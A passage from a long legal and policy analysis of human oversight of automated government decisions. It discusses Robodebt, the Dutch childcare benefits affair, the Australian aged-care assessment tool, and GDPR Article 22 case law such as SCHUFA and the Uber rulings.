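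Automation bias can look the same to an observer as the other causes. A Polish counsellor who accepted every category may have trusted the computer completely, or may have thought it was often wrong and wanted to get through the day. If an agency wrongly assumes the first explanation, it will train staff when it needs to hire more counsellors. Laux and Ruschemeier raise a related objection to the AI Act. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes, many of which the deployer controls. A duty to train staff can improve competence and reduce some automation bias, but an agency could comply with it fully and leave the other four causes unchanged.

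### Green's case against relying on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that research suggests they cannot.

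He then argues that the policies do harm as well as failing to protect people. A promise of human review makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green would shift the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Walter takes a similar view of the evidence, and would use human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

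Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight for reasons beyond reducing mistakes. They accept that overseers may rely too much on the system and lack time or knowledge. But they argue that oversight also serves accountability, because a person can answer for a decision and an AI system cannot, and that it can bring empathy to decisions. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that he is caring for his siblings and gives him more time. On this view, society might reasonably keep people involved even if a machine made fewer mistakes.

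Many people would want to explain themselves to someone before losing their income, and to be treated with dignity, however rarely the system makes mistakes. An official can also make an exception that nobody wrote into the program. But these benefits require the same conditions as catching errors. A counsellor with five minutes and a fixed list of answers has little opportunity for empathy, and one such counsellor dealt with a homeless client's poor hygiene by ticking a box for lack of "job-seeking skills". The accountability argument can also backfire, since a clerk without real power over the decision would be the scapegoat Green warns about. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly supports the purposes they describe, and they criticise it for lacking provisions on oversight at the level of the organisation.

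The Polish interviews strongly support Green's claim that requiring review does not ensure that it works, and so do the findings that Michigan reversed despite an investigator's involvement. His claim about legitimacy also has some support. The Dutch State defended SyRI by pointing to the officials who would look at each case later, and Amsterdam did much the same for Smart Check in its register entry. Dutch regulators accept selection by algorithm partly because a person will review the case afterwards, although that person usually cannot detect a biased selection. This does not prove that the agencies would have given up their systems without a reviewer to point to, since Robodebt went ahead with hardly any human review.

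The evidence that people cannot oversee algorithms is weaker. The hotline staff managed it when they had independent information, and Michigan overturned about a thousand findings in its interim review after someone reached the claimant. Reviewers' failures under bad conditions are little evidence of what they could do under good ones. This also matters for Walter's test, because an agency that cannot show that its reviewers prevent harm could respond by removing them. Michigan's computer-only findings show what may happen then. Green's version of the test would instead require the agency to give up or postpone the automation, which is much safer for the people concerned.

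Green's institutional check would probably have done more than individual reviewers to stop income averaging or a biased risk model, because both were faults in the method. In a partial example of such a check, Amsterdam tested Smart Check in a pilot, compared the results by group and abandoned it. But institutions can also approve things without really examining them. The Australian Cabinet committee approved Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that did not mention averaging. An approval process like Green's would need its own access to the evidence, and it would still miss errors in individual cases, such as an employer entering the wrong wage.

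## Review after the decision: explanation, objection and appeal

When an approved system gets one person's case wrong, that person has to notice the mistake and complain. To get a human to change the result, they usually have to find out that a computer was involved, learn why it produced that result, ask the agency to reconsider, and then go to a tribunal and perhaps a court.

On paper, Robodebt recipients and Dutch parents could take most of these steps. In Australia, very few people reached the tribunal, and almost nobody heard about the cases they won. Dutch parents could appeal to the country's highest general administrative court, but until October 2019 it upheld the repayment demands.

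### Finding out how the decision was made

Because Robodebt's debt notices did not explain the calculation, a recipient could know what she owed without knowing that DHS had averaged her income. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, writes that some people who had won at the tribunal knew by February 2017 that a crude automated method lay behind their debts. By March 2018 any interested Australian could have known, though the details stayed secret. (Carney, a law professor, sat on that tribunal and ruled against averaging himself, so he is describing events he took part in.)

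The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments announce on their websites when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. Australian law will require part of this from 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must disclose whether a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.

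That wording probably covers many recommendations and risk scores as well as fully automated debts, so in this respect it is broader than GDPR Article 22. But Carney points out that agencies will have to report only that they use automation, not how it works. The privacy policy would not have had to tell Robodebt recipients that their debts were calculated by averaging their income.

### Winning at the tribunal

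A recipient who wanted to challenge a debt first had to ask for an internal review, generally by an authorised review officer. If the officer upheld the debt, the recipient could apply to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). Its members decided the facts and the law afresh (called "merits review" in Australia) instead of only checking whether the agency had acted lawfully. In social security cases, this review was free and informal.

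Some people who took their Robodebt cases to the tribunal succeeded. From 2017, tribunal members rejected debts based on average income from tax records, holding that an average did not prove what a person had earned in any particular fortnight. The Federal Court did not declare much the same until November 2019.

Few people outside the department could learn of these rulings, because the first tier heard social security cases in private and did not publish its decisions. DHS did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which did publish. From there, a case could have reached the Federal Court, whose view of the law the department would have had to follow. A first-tier decision settled only the debt under review, so the department could accept the loss and go on averaging other people's income. Carney calls this "gaming" and believes the purpose was to keep the rulings from becoming known.

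He also finds that the tribunal rarely had the chance to rule. By his count, Robodebt raised 794,000 faulty debts against 526,000 people, and about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 in total, reached external review. That is fewer than one case per 1,000 people, even using the Federal Court's smaller figure of 433,000 people from the class action. In September 2016, the scheme sent out 20,000 notifications a week, or more than 400 for each hour of a 40-hour week.

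Because nobody had labelled the tribunal files as Robodebt cases, finding them for the royal commission meant searching the debt files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible, so nobody knows how many people sought internal review, lost, and went no further.

### Getting a ruling to reach other people

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made five recommendations about the tribunal, numbered 20.1 to 20.5.

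- **20.1:** Services Australia should identify first-tier cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to the attention of senior officials in both departments.
- **20.2:** It should train the lawyers who advise on these decisions, including on when to recommend an appeal, on the duty to pay due regard to the tribunal's decisions, and on the government's obligations as a "model litigant".
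- **20.3:** The Department of Social Services should have a system for bringing significant decisions to its secretary.
- **20.4:** The body replacing the AAT should publish first-instance social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have implications for policy.
- **20.5:** The government should bring back the Administrative Review Council, which had advised on the review system as a whole, or create a similar body.

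The first three would help a department where important rulings fail to reach senior officials. They would do much less if Carney is right about the motive, because officials who want to keep a ruling quiet have little use for a better way to circulate it. Publication would take that choice away from them. If the 2017 decisions had been published, a welfare lawyer in another city could have read one and used the same argument the next week.

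Australia replaced the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) in October 2024. Its president can send important cases to a special panel, and other members, apart from judges, must take its decisions into account. The tribunal's leaders can also refer a systemic problem to the minister, the head of the department or the revived council. The department then has three months to report what it has done.

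An early test again involved income. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that a recipient's earnings had apparently not been allocated to the correct payment fortnights. According to Carney, the department suspended recovery of the affected overpayments reasonably promptly, so one person's case did protect others. The new tribunal made the issue its first systemic referral that December, but in March 2025 the Administrative Review Council declined to hold an inquiry.

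A tribunal can only find patterns in the cases people bring to it. Automated cancellations of unemployment payments did not comply with the law from April 2022 onwards, but the tribunal neither detected this nor referred it to anyone. The department eventually noticed the problem and paused the cancellations itself.

A government also does not have to change a system when its flaw is exposed. In Britain, Universal Credit could treat people with irregular pay dates as having far more income in one month than the next, and the findings against it resembled those in the Australian case. Carney reports that the government refused to change the general scheme and successfully argued that rebuilding it would cost too much.

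### The Dutch courts and the all-or-nothing rule

A Dutch parent who disagreed with Toeslagen first lodged an objection with the agency, normally within six weeks. The parent could then appeal to a district court and finally to the judicial division of the Council of State. The judges did not depend on the agency for their jobs, could see the parent's bank statements and had the power to annul the repayment demand.

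For years, however, the Council of State read the law as strictly as Toeslagen did, and lower courts generally followed. The mother in the earlier example, who was €50 short, could have presented her case perfectly and still owed €12,000.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and ruled that Toeslagen could base the benefit on the costs a parent had demonstrably paid. The agency could also reclaim less than the full amount if reclaiming all of it would have disproportionate consequences. Under this ruling, the mother would have owed €48. The court had previously said the provisions did not allow this, and Parliament had not amended them in between.

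The 2020 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had for years helped to maintain a harsh practice that the law did not require. In a review of its own rulings published in November 2021, the Council of State largely accepted this criticism and found that it had kept to its strict approach for too long. The head of its judicial division apologised to the parents.

Australian tribunal members read the law correctly, but their decisions had no effect beyond the individual case. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the Council of State misread the law, and its reading applied to every parent, including those who never appealed. When the Council corrected its reading, the correction reached fewer parents, because a Dutch decision that nobody challenges in time normally becomes final, even if a court later reads the law differently. Most parents needed the government's separate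 compensation scheme.

Parents also had no simple way to challenge the risk model in court. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain in *Netherlands* that the administrative courts review individual decisions and can, while doing so, examine the regulation or policy rule behind them. Someone who objects to an agency's use of an algorithm as such has to go to the civil courts, as the organisations that sued over SyRI did. A parent who wanted to contest both the €12,000 and the model that had selected her might therefore have needed two lawsuits.

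Dutch law defines a decision as a written legal act, so a risk score presumably does not count as one. Students had no penalty to object to if DUO's inspectors visited them and found nothing.

### Who gets as far as an appeal

Appeal is a useful safeguard because the person concerned often has information the computer lacks, and an independent tribunal has no savings target to meet. Appeals also cost an agency very little when its decisions are good. Carney thinks the Australian reforms have restored adequate routes for individual grievances, although he doubts that many people will use them.

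The Administrative Appeals Tribunal charged Robodebt recipients nothing and did not insist on formalities, yet only about one debt in 2,000 reached it, so fees do not explain why so few people appealed. People first had to suspect that an official demand was wrong. Then they had to find old payslips, get through an internal review and bear the strain of a dispute with an agency whose payments they might rely on for rent. Researchers call these obstacles administrative burdens, and they fall hardest on people with little money, education or confidence in dealing with officials. An agency can add to these burdens on purpose, and many people will pay rather than dispute the debt.

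The number of appeals is a poor guide to the quality of the decisions. If an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions and five people appeal, it may correct all five and report that it resolved every complaint. The other 9,995 cases look like correct decisions in its records. A high success rate among those who appeal doesn't show how many of the other decisions were wrong either, since the people who persist may have had the strongest cases.

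An appeal also takes time, and a wrongful debt can harm the person before the appeal is decided. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. That rule could not have protected Amato's tax refund, because she did not know about the debt in time to dispute it.

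### What the EU rights would have added

EU law gives three different rights to people who want to question an automated decision, but none was written with an unlawful debt scheme in mind.

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but these rights don't apply when a benefits agency relies on a law that authorises the automated decision. Such an agency may argue that its ordinary objection procedure is enough. Where the rights apply, the intervention comes "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data, so the reviewer may be an employee of the agency that made the decision. The article does not require the agency to prove its case or suspend the debt while the decision is being contested.

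If a Robodebt recipient had been given the full right to human review, an official would have listened to her and might have cancelled the debt if she had kept her payslips. Without them, an official who followed DHS's instructions would have confirmed it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an official already handled the mother's case, and a judge would review it if she appealed.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment suggested she could not afford it. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

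The Court held that the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complicated formula is not. If the organisation claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs her right of access against the organisation's interest in secrecy. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

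This would have helped the Robodebt recipient most. DHS would have had to tell the man in the earlier example something like: "We spread your wages over 26 fortnights. If your employer had reported that the job ended in December, you would owe nothing." He would have seen the mistake at once and known what evidence to send. But he would have had to ask first, and he would not have learned from the answer that the method was unlawful for everyone.

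A Dutch parent could have expected less from the duty to explain. It applies at least to automated decisions covered by Article 22, and Toeslagen would have replied that an official had decided her case. She mainly needed to know which document was missing, which is a question about the official's reasons, not the computer's logic. An explanation of the model might have revealed the use of nationality, but only after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and only if the explanation covered that indicator.

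Article 86 of the AI Act fits the parent's situation better because it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with some exceptions. The systems covered include those public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

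EU or national law can make exceptions to the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It entitles her to an explanation but not to a new decision. An agency might also argue that it did not decide "on the basis of" a score if the official never saw it, as was roughly the case at Toeslagen.

| Right | Robodebt recipient | Dutch parent |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention and contest, GDPR Article 22(3) | Not guaranteed for decisions authorised by law; an official following instructions could confirm the debt | Little, since officials already decided each case |
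| Information on the logic, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Would probably have revealed the averaging to anyone who asked | Doubtful, since the model only selected the claim |
| Explanation, AI Act Article 86 | Nothing, since Robodebt used fixed rules and not AI | Possibly the model's role and the reason for the demand, but no reduction |

The Robodebt recipient could have used an explanation to win his appeal. Before October 2019, the Dutch parent would still have owed €12,000 even if an explanation had helped her understand exactly why.

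### Aged care: a result the assessor cannot change

Australia now has another automated system that staff cannot overrule. The Integrated Assessment Tool helps decide how much government-funded care an older person receives. Assessors enter answers about the person's needs, and a rules-based algorithm assigns the person a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. For care at home, a separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

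The government introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool in its present role in November 2025. Staff previously had an override function, but Aged Care Guide reports that the government removed it without consulting care providers or consumer advocates. Officials were already thinking about overrides that October, when one of them sent a high-importance email headed "Dot points on override", included in the Department of Health and Aged Care's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

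The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions, even when they judge a result clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the royal commission's recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions.

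A fresh assessment can solve only some problems if the assessor cannot replace the algorithm's result. A second assessor can correct a mistaken record that a woman can bathe without help. But if every answer was right and the algorithm still gave her too little care, the same answers will produce the same level of care again. She would also have had to wait for another appointment. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were already waiting, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

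Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. The Ombudsman did not test its clinical results. *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, reports that review requests rose nearly six-fold in a year, which shows dissatisfaction but does not measure the error rate. The opposition also says that the current algorithm had no live trial. The department points to 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that informed changes to the algorithm. Both accounts may be accurate, because the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions.

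The department has a reasonable argument for uniform results. Money for aged care is limited, and a standard method should treat people with the same needs alike. If assessors could change any result, families who argue well might get more than others. But the department could let assessors override a result if they give written reasons, and check who benefits from the overrides. That would address the risk without forcing an assessor to sign a result she believes is unsafe.

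The Senate has pressed for such a power. By early July 2026 it had passed opposition senator Anne Ruston's bill, with only the governing Labor party against, as The Weekly Source (2026) reported. The bill would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output and would require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. The bill had not given assessors this authority when the Ombudsman reported in October. In late November a Senate committee again called for immediate legislation in its interim report, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, adds that an override would not repair the algorithm itself.

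The government prefers a narrower route, which it expects to open in January 2027. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in July that this route would let the official who makes the final decision escalate a case to the department's secretary. The proposals differ mainly in who may change a result and how wrong that result must be.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | A qualified assessor | When clinical judgement says the output is wrong |
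| Ombudsman's recommendation | The official who decides on the assessment | When the outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |
| Government's plan | The department's secretary, after an official escalates the case | In exceptional circumstances |

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, objects that the government's remedy covers only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that she has introduced a bill requiring human oversight and override for high-risk automated decisions across the federal government, along with a right to fast review.

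Her criticism of the threshold is persuasive. An assessor may be right that a woman needs one level more care than the algorithm allows, yet be unable to call the result clearly incorrect. The secretary's office would also become a bottleneck if even a small share of the more than 200,000 assessments a year went there. The woman would again depend on someone else to decide whether her case should be referred.

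The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the algorithm's results. If so, they could test the algorithm on many invented cases without waiting for anyone to appeal. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

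## GDPR Article 22: when a decision counts as solely automated

The GDPR's right to human intervention applies only to decisions that Article 22 covers. A government agency can loosen the article's restrictions in two main ways, by relying on a law that authorises the automation or by having an official take part so that the decision is no longer based "solely" on automated processing.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions, and the GDPR adopted it.

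### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, in its preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. A legal effect changes someone's rights or obligations, as a demand to repay a benefit does. Other significant effects are harder to define. Nobody has a right to a loan, but a refusal can still leave a family without the car they need to get to work.

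Automated processing includes profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, for example to predict their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. The article also covers fixed rules, such as an income limit.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Article 29 Working Party read it as a prohibition. The EU Court of Justice confirmed that reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A prohibition binds an agency whether or not anyone objects. A right that people have to invoke would have done little for Robodebt recipients, most of whom did not know how DHS had calculated their debts.

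### The exception governments need

Two of the three exceptions to the prohibition, contract and consent, are of little use to a benefits agency. Benefits are not paid under a contract, and consent counts only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when they could lose their income by refusing. Agencies therefore need the third exception, an EU or national law that authorises the decision and protects the people affected. Recital 71 mentions laws for monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion.

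A country can pass such a law for each system or adopt a general one. The Netherlands adopted a general one in Article 40 of its GDPR implementing act, the Uitvoeringswet AVG. It allows organisations to make solely automated decisions that are not based on profiling if this is necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a task in the public interest. They must also take suitable measures to protect people. Private organisations meet this requirement if they give people the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. The act does not specify what public authorities must provide.

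A Dutch agency can therefore use a computer to calculate a benefit from a declared income without asking parliament for a special law, but it cannot use this exception for a model that predicts who will commit fraud. This distinction is sensible if profiling is the main danger, but a fixed rule can also produce wrong decisions for hundreds of thousands of people at once.

### How a person can take a decision outside the article

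In the hypothetical case of the misreported payslip, the agency's computer sends the woman a demand for €600, so Article 22 applies. If the agency requires an official to click "confirm" before the demand goes out, it can argue that a person made the decision, even though the calculation and the evidence are the same. An official who confirms 300 debts in an eight-hour day has at most 96 seconds for each.

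Under guidelines from the data protection authorities' Working Party, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. Rijo quotes the guidelines as ruling out a "token review". The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them in May 2018.

The guidelines resolve the easy cases but are less helpful when an official spends four minutes on each file and changes one result in fifty. She has some influence, but whether it is enough to keep the decisions from counting as solely automated depends on what she can see and do in that time. The guidelines also do not bind the courts.

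Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud and said that employees in a specialist team had investigated them. A lower court accepted this as human involvement, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had failed to show that the employees' role was much more than purely symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated automatic pay deductions and fraud probability scores as decisions under Article 22.

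The Uber ruling is important for the word "symbolic", but equally because the court expected the company to explain what happened inside its offices, which the drivers could not have known. An agency in the same position would have to show not only that it had reviewers, but also what they read and what they could change.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies banks and other businesses with scores that predict whether a person will repay. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the CJEU calls OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her.

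OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she considered wrong. The company told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She sued the commissioner in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

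On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. On the first of the three conditions, the court held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score by profiling. The Wiesbaden court had also found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with an insufficient score, so the score significantly affected the consumer before any bank employee acted.

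The CJEU examined the credit score instead of the loan refusal, which made the loan officer's role much less important. An officer's signature might mean that the refusal was not solely automated, but no officer had helped to calculate the score. The officer's conduct mattered only as evidence of how heavily the lender relied on the score. The more routinely she followed it, the stronger the case that SCHUFA's score was itself the automated decision.

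On the other reading, SCHUFA had made no decision and so would have owed OQ no explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might have owed her one, but banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU considered this a gap in protection that could let two companies circumvent Article 22 by dividing a decision between them.

The CJEU also set limits on laws that authorise automated decisions, and these limits matter more to governments than its findings on credit scoring. It held that such a law must provide at least the rights that Article 22(3) guarantees for decisions based on contract or consent, including the right to human intervention. The law must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The processing must also comply with the GDPR's general principles, including the requirement that personal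 data be accurate.

A benefit recipient therefore probably has a right to human intervention even when a law authorises the automated decision, although the text of Article 22 suggests otherwise. The ruling does not specify what the person who intervenes must be able to see or change.

### How strong the reliance must be

The CJEU did not quantify "draws strongly". It also used the phrase "determining role", which may or may not mean the same thing. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges took the strength of the reliance from the Wiesbaden court's description and did not investigate it themselves. In the next case, a national court will therefore again have to establish the facts.

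Those facts can be hard to interpret. If a bank refuses 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores, it may be following the score blindly, or its staff may have examined each file and found good reasons to refuse. It would be more revealing to look only at applicants whose scores were low but whose payslips and bank statements were in order. If the bank also refused nearly all of these, the score was decisive. If it lent to most of them, its staff were using other evidence. A claimant would rarely have access to such files, so it matters a lot whether the court expects the organisation to produce them.

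The ruling's best-known successor, the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025, concerns what an organisation must explain once a decision counts as automated, and does not settle this question. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the missing information.

The Dutch data protection authority took action against Uber again in August 2026, fining it EUR 824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority based the fine on Article 22 and on the duty to inform people in Article 13. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority examined the years 2018 to 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Software could suspend drivers suspected of fraud or with ratings considered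 too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

Xinhua writes that Uber had failed to provide "adequate human review", while Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that there was none. If nobody looked at the drivers' files, the decisions were solely automated under any reading, and the fine gives others little guidance on how much review would have been enough. Uber has appealed, so a court may have to address that question if the company argues, as it did in Amsterdam, that its staff were involved.

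### Applying the test to Robodebt

Australia is outside the GDPR, so Article 22 applies to Robodebt only hypothetically. Debts from the online versions of the scheme would most easily fall under it, because a debt has legal effects and no official decided these. DHS might have argued that the staff who answered enquiries, or the recipients who entered their own figures on the website, provided human involvement. But the staff could not override the system, and a person accused of owing money can hardly serve as the agency's human reviewer.

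It is less clear whether decisions under the manual version of 2015–16 were solely automated, because officers handled the cases. If officers were free to ask the employer for pay records or to drop the case, a court might conclude that people had made these decisions, even if they made them badly, but if their instructions left them no choice, their involvement was symbolic. The written instructions and any record of officers refusing to raise a debt from averaged income would help settle this.

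DHS would then have looked for an authorising law. Australian social security legislation already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that permission alone would not be enough, because the law must also provide a right to human intervention and safeguards against error. Averaging would also have been hard to reconcile with the duty to keep data accurate.

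The Dutch general exception would not have covered DHS's debts that had no basis in law, because it covers only decisions that the organisation needs to make to meet a legal obligation or perform a public task. Otherwise, it might have suited DHS better, because averaging is a fixed rule. It is debatable whether applying that rule to someone's wages counts as profiling, since it does estimate their economic situation.

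A European court could therefore have stopped Robodebt under Article 22, at least in its online form. The department could have responded by giving each case to an official who had real discretion but believed the department's claim that averaging was valid. The decisions would then have fallen outside the article, and most of the debts might have been the same. Claimants would have had to challenge the averaging under social security law, as Masterton and Amato did.

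### Applying it to the Dutch model

The GDPR applied for only the last year and a half that Toeslagen's model ran, from May 2018 to November 2019. The two possible decisions to examine under Article 22 are the demand for repayment and the selection for a check.

An official made the demand after reading the parent's documents. Most officials had probably not seen the score, so they could not have drawn strongly on it. Although they applied the law harshly, the decisions were still human. On this view, the mother who lost €12,000 over €50 had no claim under Article 22.

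The selection of applications for checking is a better candidate for a solely automated decision. The computer picked the applications, and nobody decided first whether a check was justified. SCHUFA makes it easier to treat such a score as a decision, because the score's effect can lie in what others do next. It is less clear whether a check affected the parent significantly. A new applicant without savings might have been unable to pay the childcare centre while Toeslagen held back the money. Parents who already received the benefit have a weaker case, because their payments continued. A court would want to know how long each group waited and how many lost their childcare in the meantime.

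A court would also have to decide whether SCHUFA applies when the same body produces the score and makes the decision. The CJEU emphasised that three parties were involved in SCHUFA and that the bank could not explain a score produced by another company. Toeslagen both produced the scores and decided the claims, so the gap in protection was smaller. That difference may not matter, since the ruling's broad definition of a decision does not depend on who employs the official.

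If the selection was an automated decision, Toeslagen needed a specific law authorising it, with safeguards, including measures against discrimination. The general exception in the Dutch implementing act could not cover the selection because the model profiled parents. Under the Dutch data protection authority's 2024 advice, an agency needs no specific law if a meaningful human assessment follows the selection. That is workable for agencies, but it assumes that the later assessment can undo the effects of being selected. A later assessment could not undo the delay for a parent who had already waited for her money.

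### Applying it to SyRI

SyRI was structurally closer to SCHUFA, because one organisation produced the hits and others could act on the risk reports. The Hague District Court also found that a report significantly affected a person's private life.

Unlike SCHUFA, SyRI had analysts who checked the hits before anyone received a report. If they examined the underlying records and dropped a substantial number of hits, the report was partly their work. If they forwarded almost every hit, or could not see why the model had flagged a person, their role was close to that of Uber's specialist team. Their notes on individual cases would be better evidence of their role than the share of hits they removed.

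A claimant could argue that the hit itself was the decision, so the analysts' later review would not make it any less automated. But a hit might have had no consequences for someone the analysts cleared, and its effect would then be hard to call significant. For everyone else, the court would have to know how strongly the analysts drew on the hit and how strongly the receiving bodies drew on the report.

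If Article 22 did apply, the State could have cited the SyRI legislation as the authorising law. The court found the legislation's safeguards inadequate under the right to private life, so those safeguards would probably also have failed as the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

### The proposed rewrite

Article 22 may soon change. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, would rewrite the article's opening paragraphs. Member states removed the rewrite from their draft in February 2026 and restored part of it in May.

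| Text | How Article 22 begins | Exception for contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | The decision must be necessary for the contract |
| Commission, November 2025 | Such decisions "may be" taken, but only in the three permitted situations | The same, regardless of whether a person could have taken the decision |
| Council draft, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | No change to the GDPR |
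| Council draft, May 2026 | A right, as in the GDPR | Apparently the Commission's wording |

The February draft is the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed the deletion and urged negotiators not to reopen the subject. The Council's May text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), made the article a right again but apparently kept the wider exception for contracts.

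The dispute is about the word "necessary". An online lender can nearly always hire people to read applications, so on a strict reading it could almost never use the exception. Supporters of the change want legal certainty on this point. According to the recital in the Council of the EU's May draft, a company may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

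EDRi objects that the Commission's draft would let companies justify automated decisions more easily. That is a fair reading, because the draft compares automated methods only with each other, not with human decisions, so a company could choose automation simply because it is cheaper. However, the customer would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, and a rule that made the exception unusable would also be odd. EDRi's broader complaint, that the draft weakens the structure of the article, is legally less convincing, because a rule that allows something "only where" certain conditions are met still prohibits it in all other cases.

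The rewrite would change little for benefits agencies. Neither the Commission's text nor the May draft alters the exception for decisions authorised by law, and neither explains how much human involvement prevents a decision from being "solely" automated. An agency that adds an official with 96 seconds per file could still argue that its decisions are not solely automated, and claimants could still use the existing guidelines and rulings to dispute this.

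Other parts of the package may matter more to people in dispute with a government. The May draft would let organisations refuse requests for information, or charge for them, if they can demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. One example in the recital is a deliberate intention to burden public authorities. If thousands of people with similar debts asked the same agency how it had calculated the debts, the requests would burden the agency, and it might be tempted to call them an abusive campaign. It would have to prove the intention, which should protect most of the people asking. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the package would weaken employees' data rights.

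The May draft is also more protective in what it requires organisations to tell people. The Commission wanted to exempt organisations from telling people certain things they probably know already. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the revised text does not allow this exemption in employment or in dealings with public authorities.

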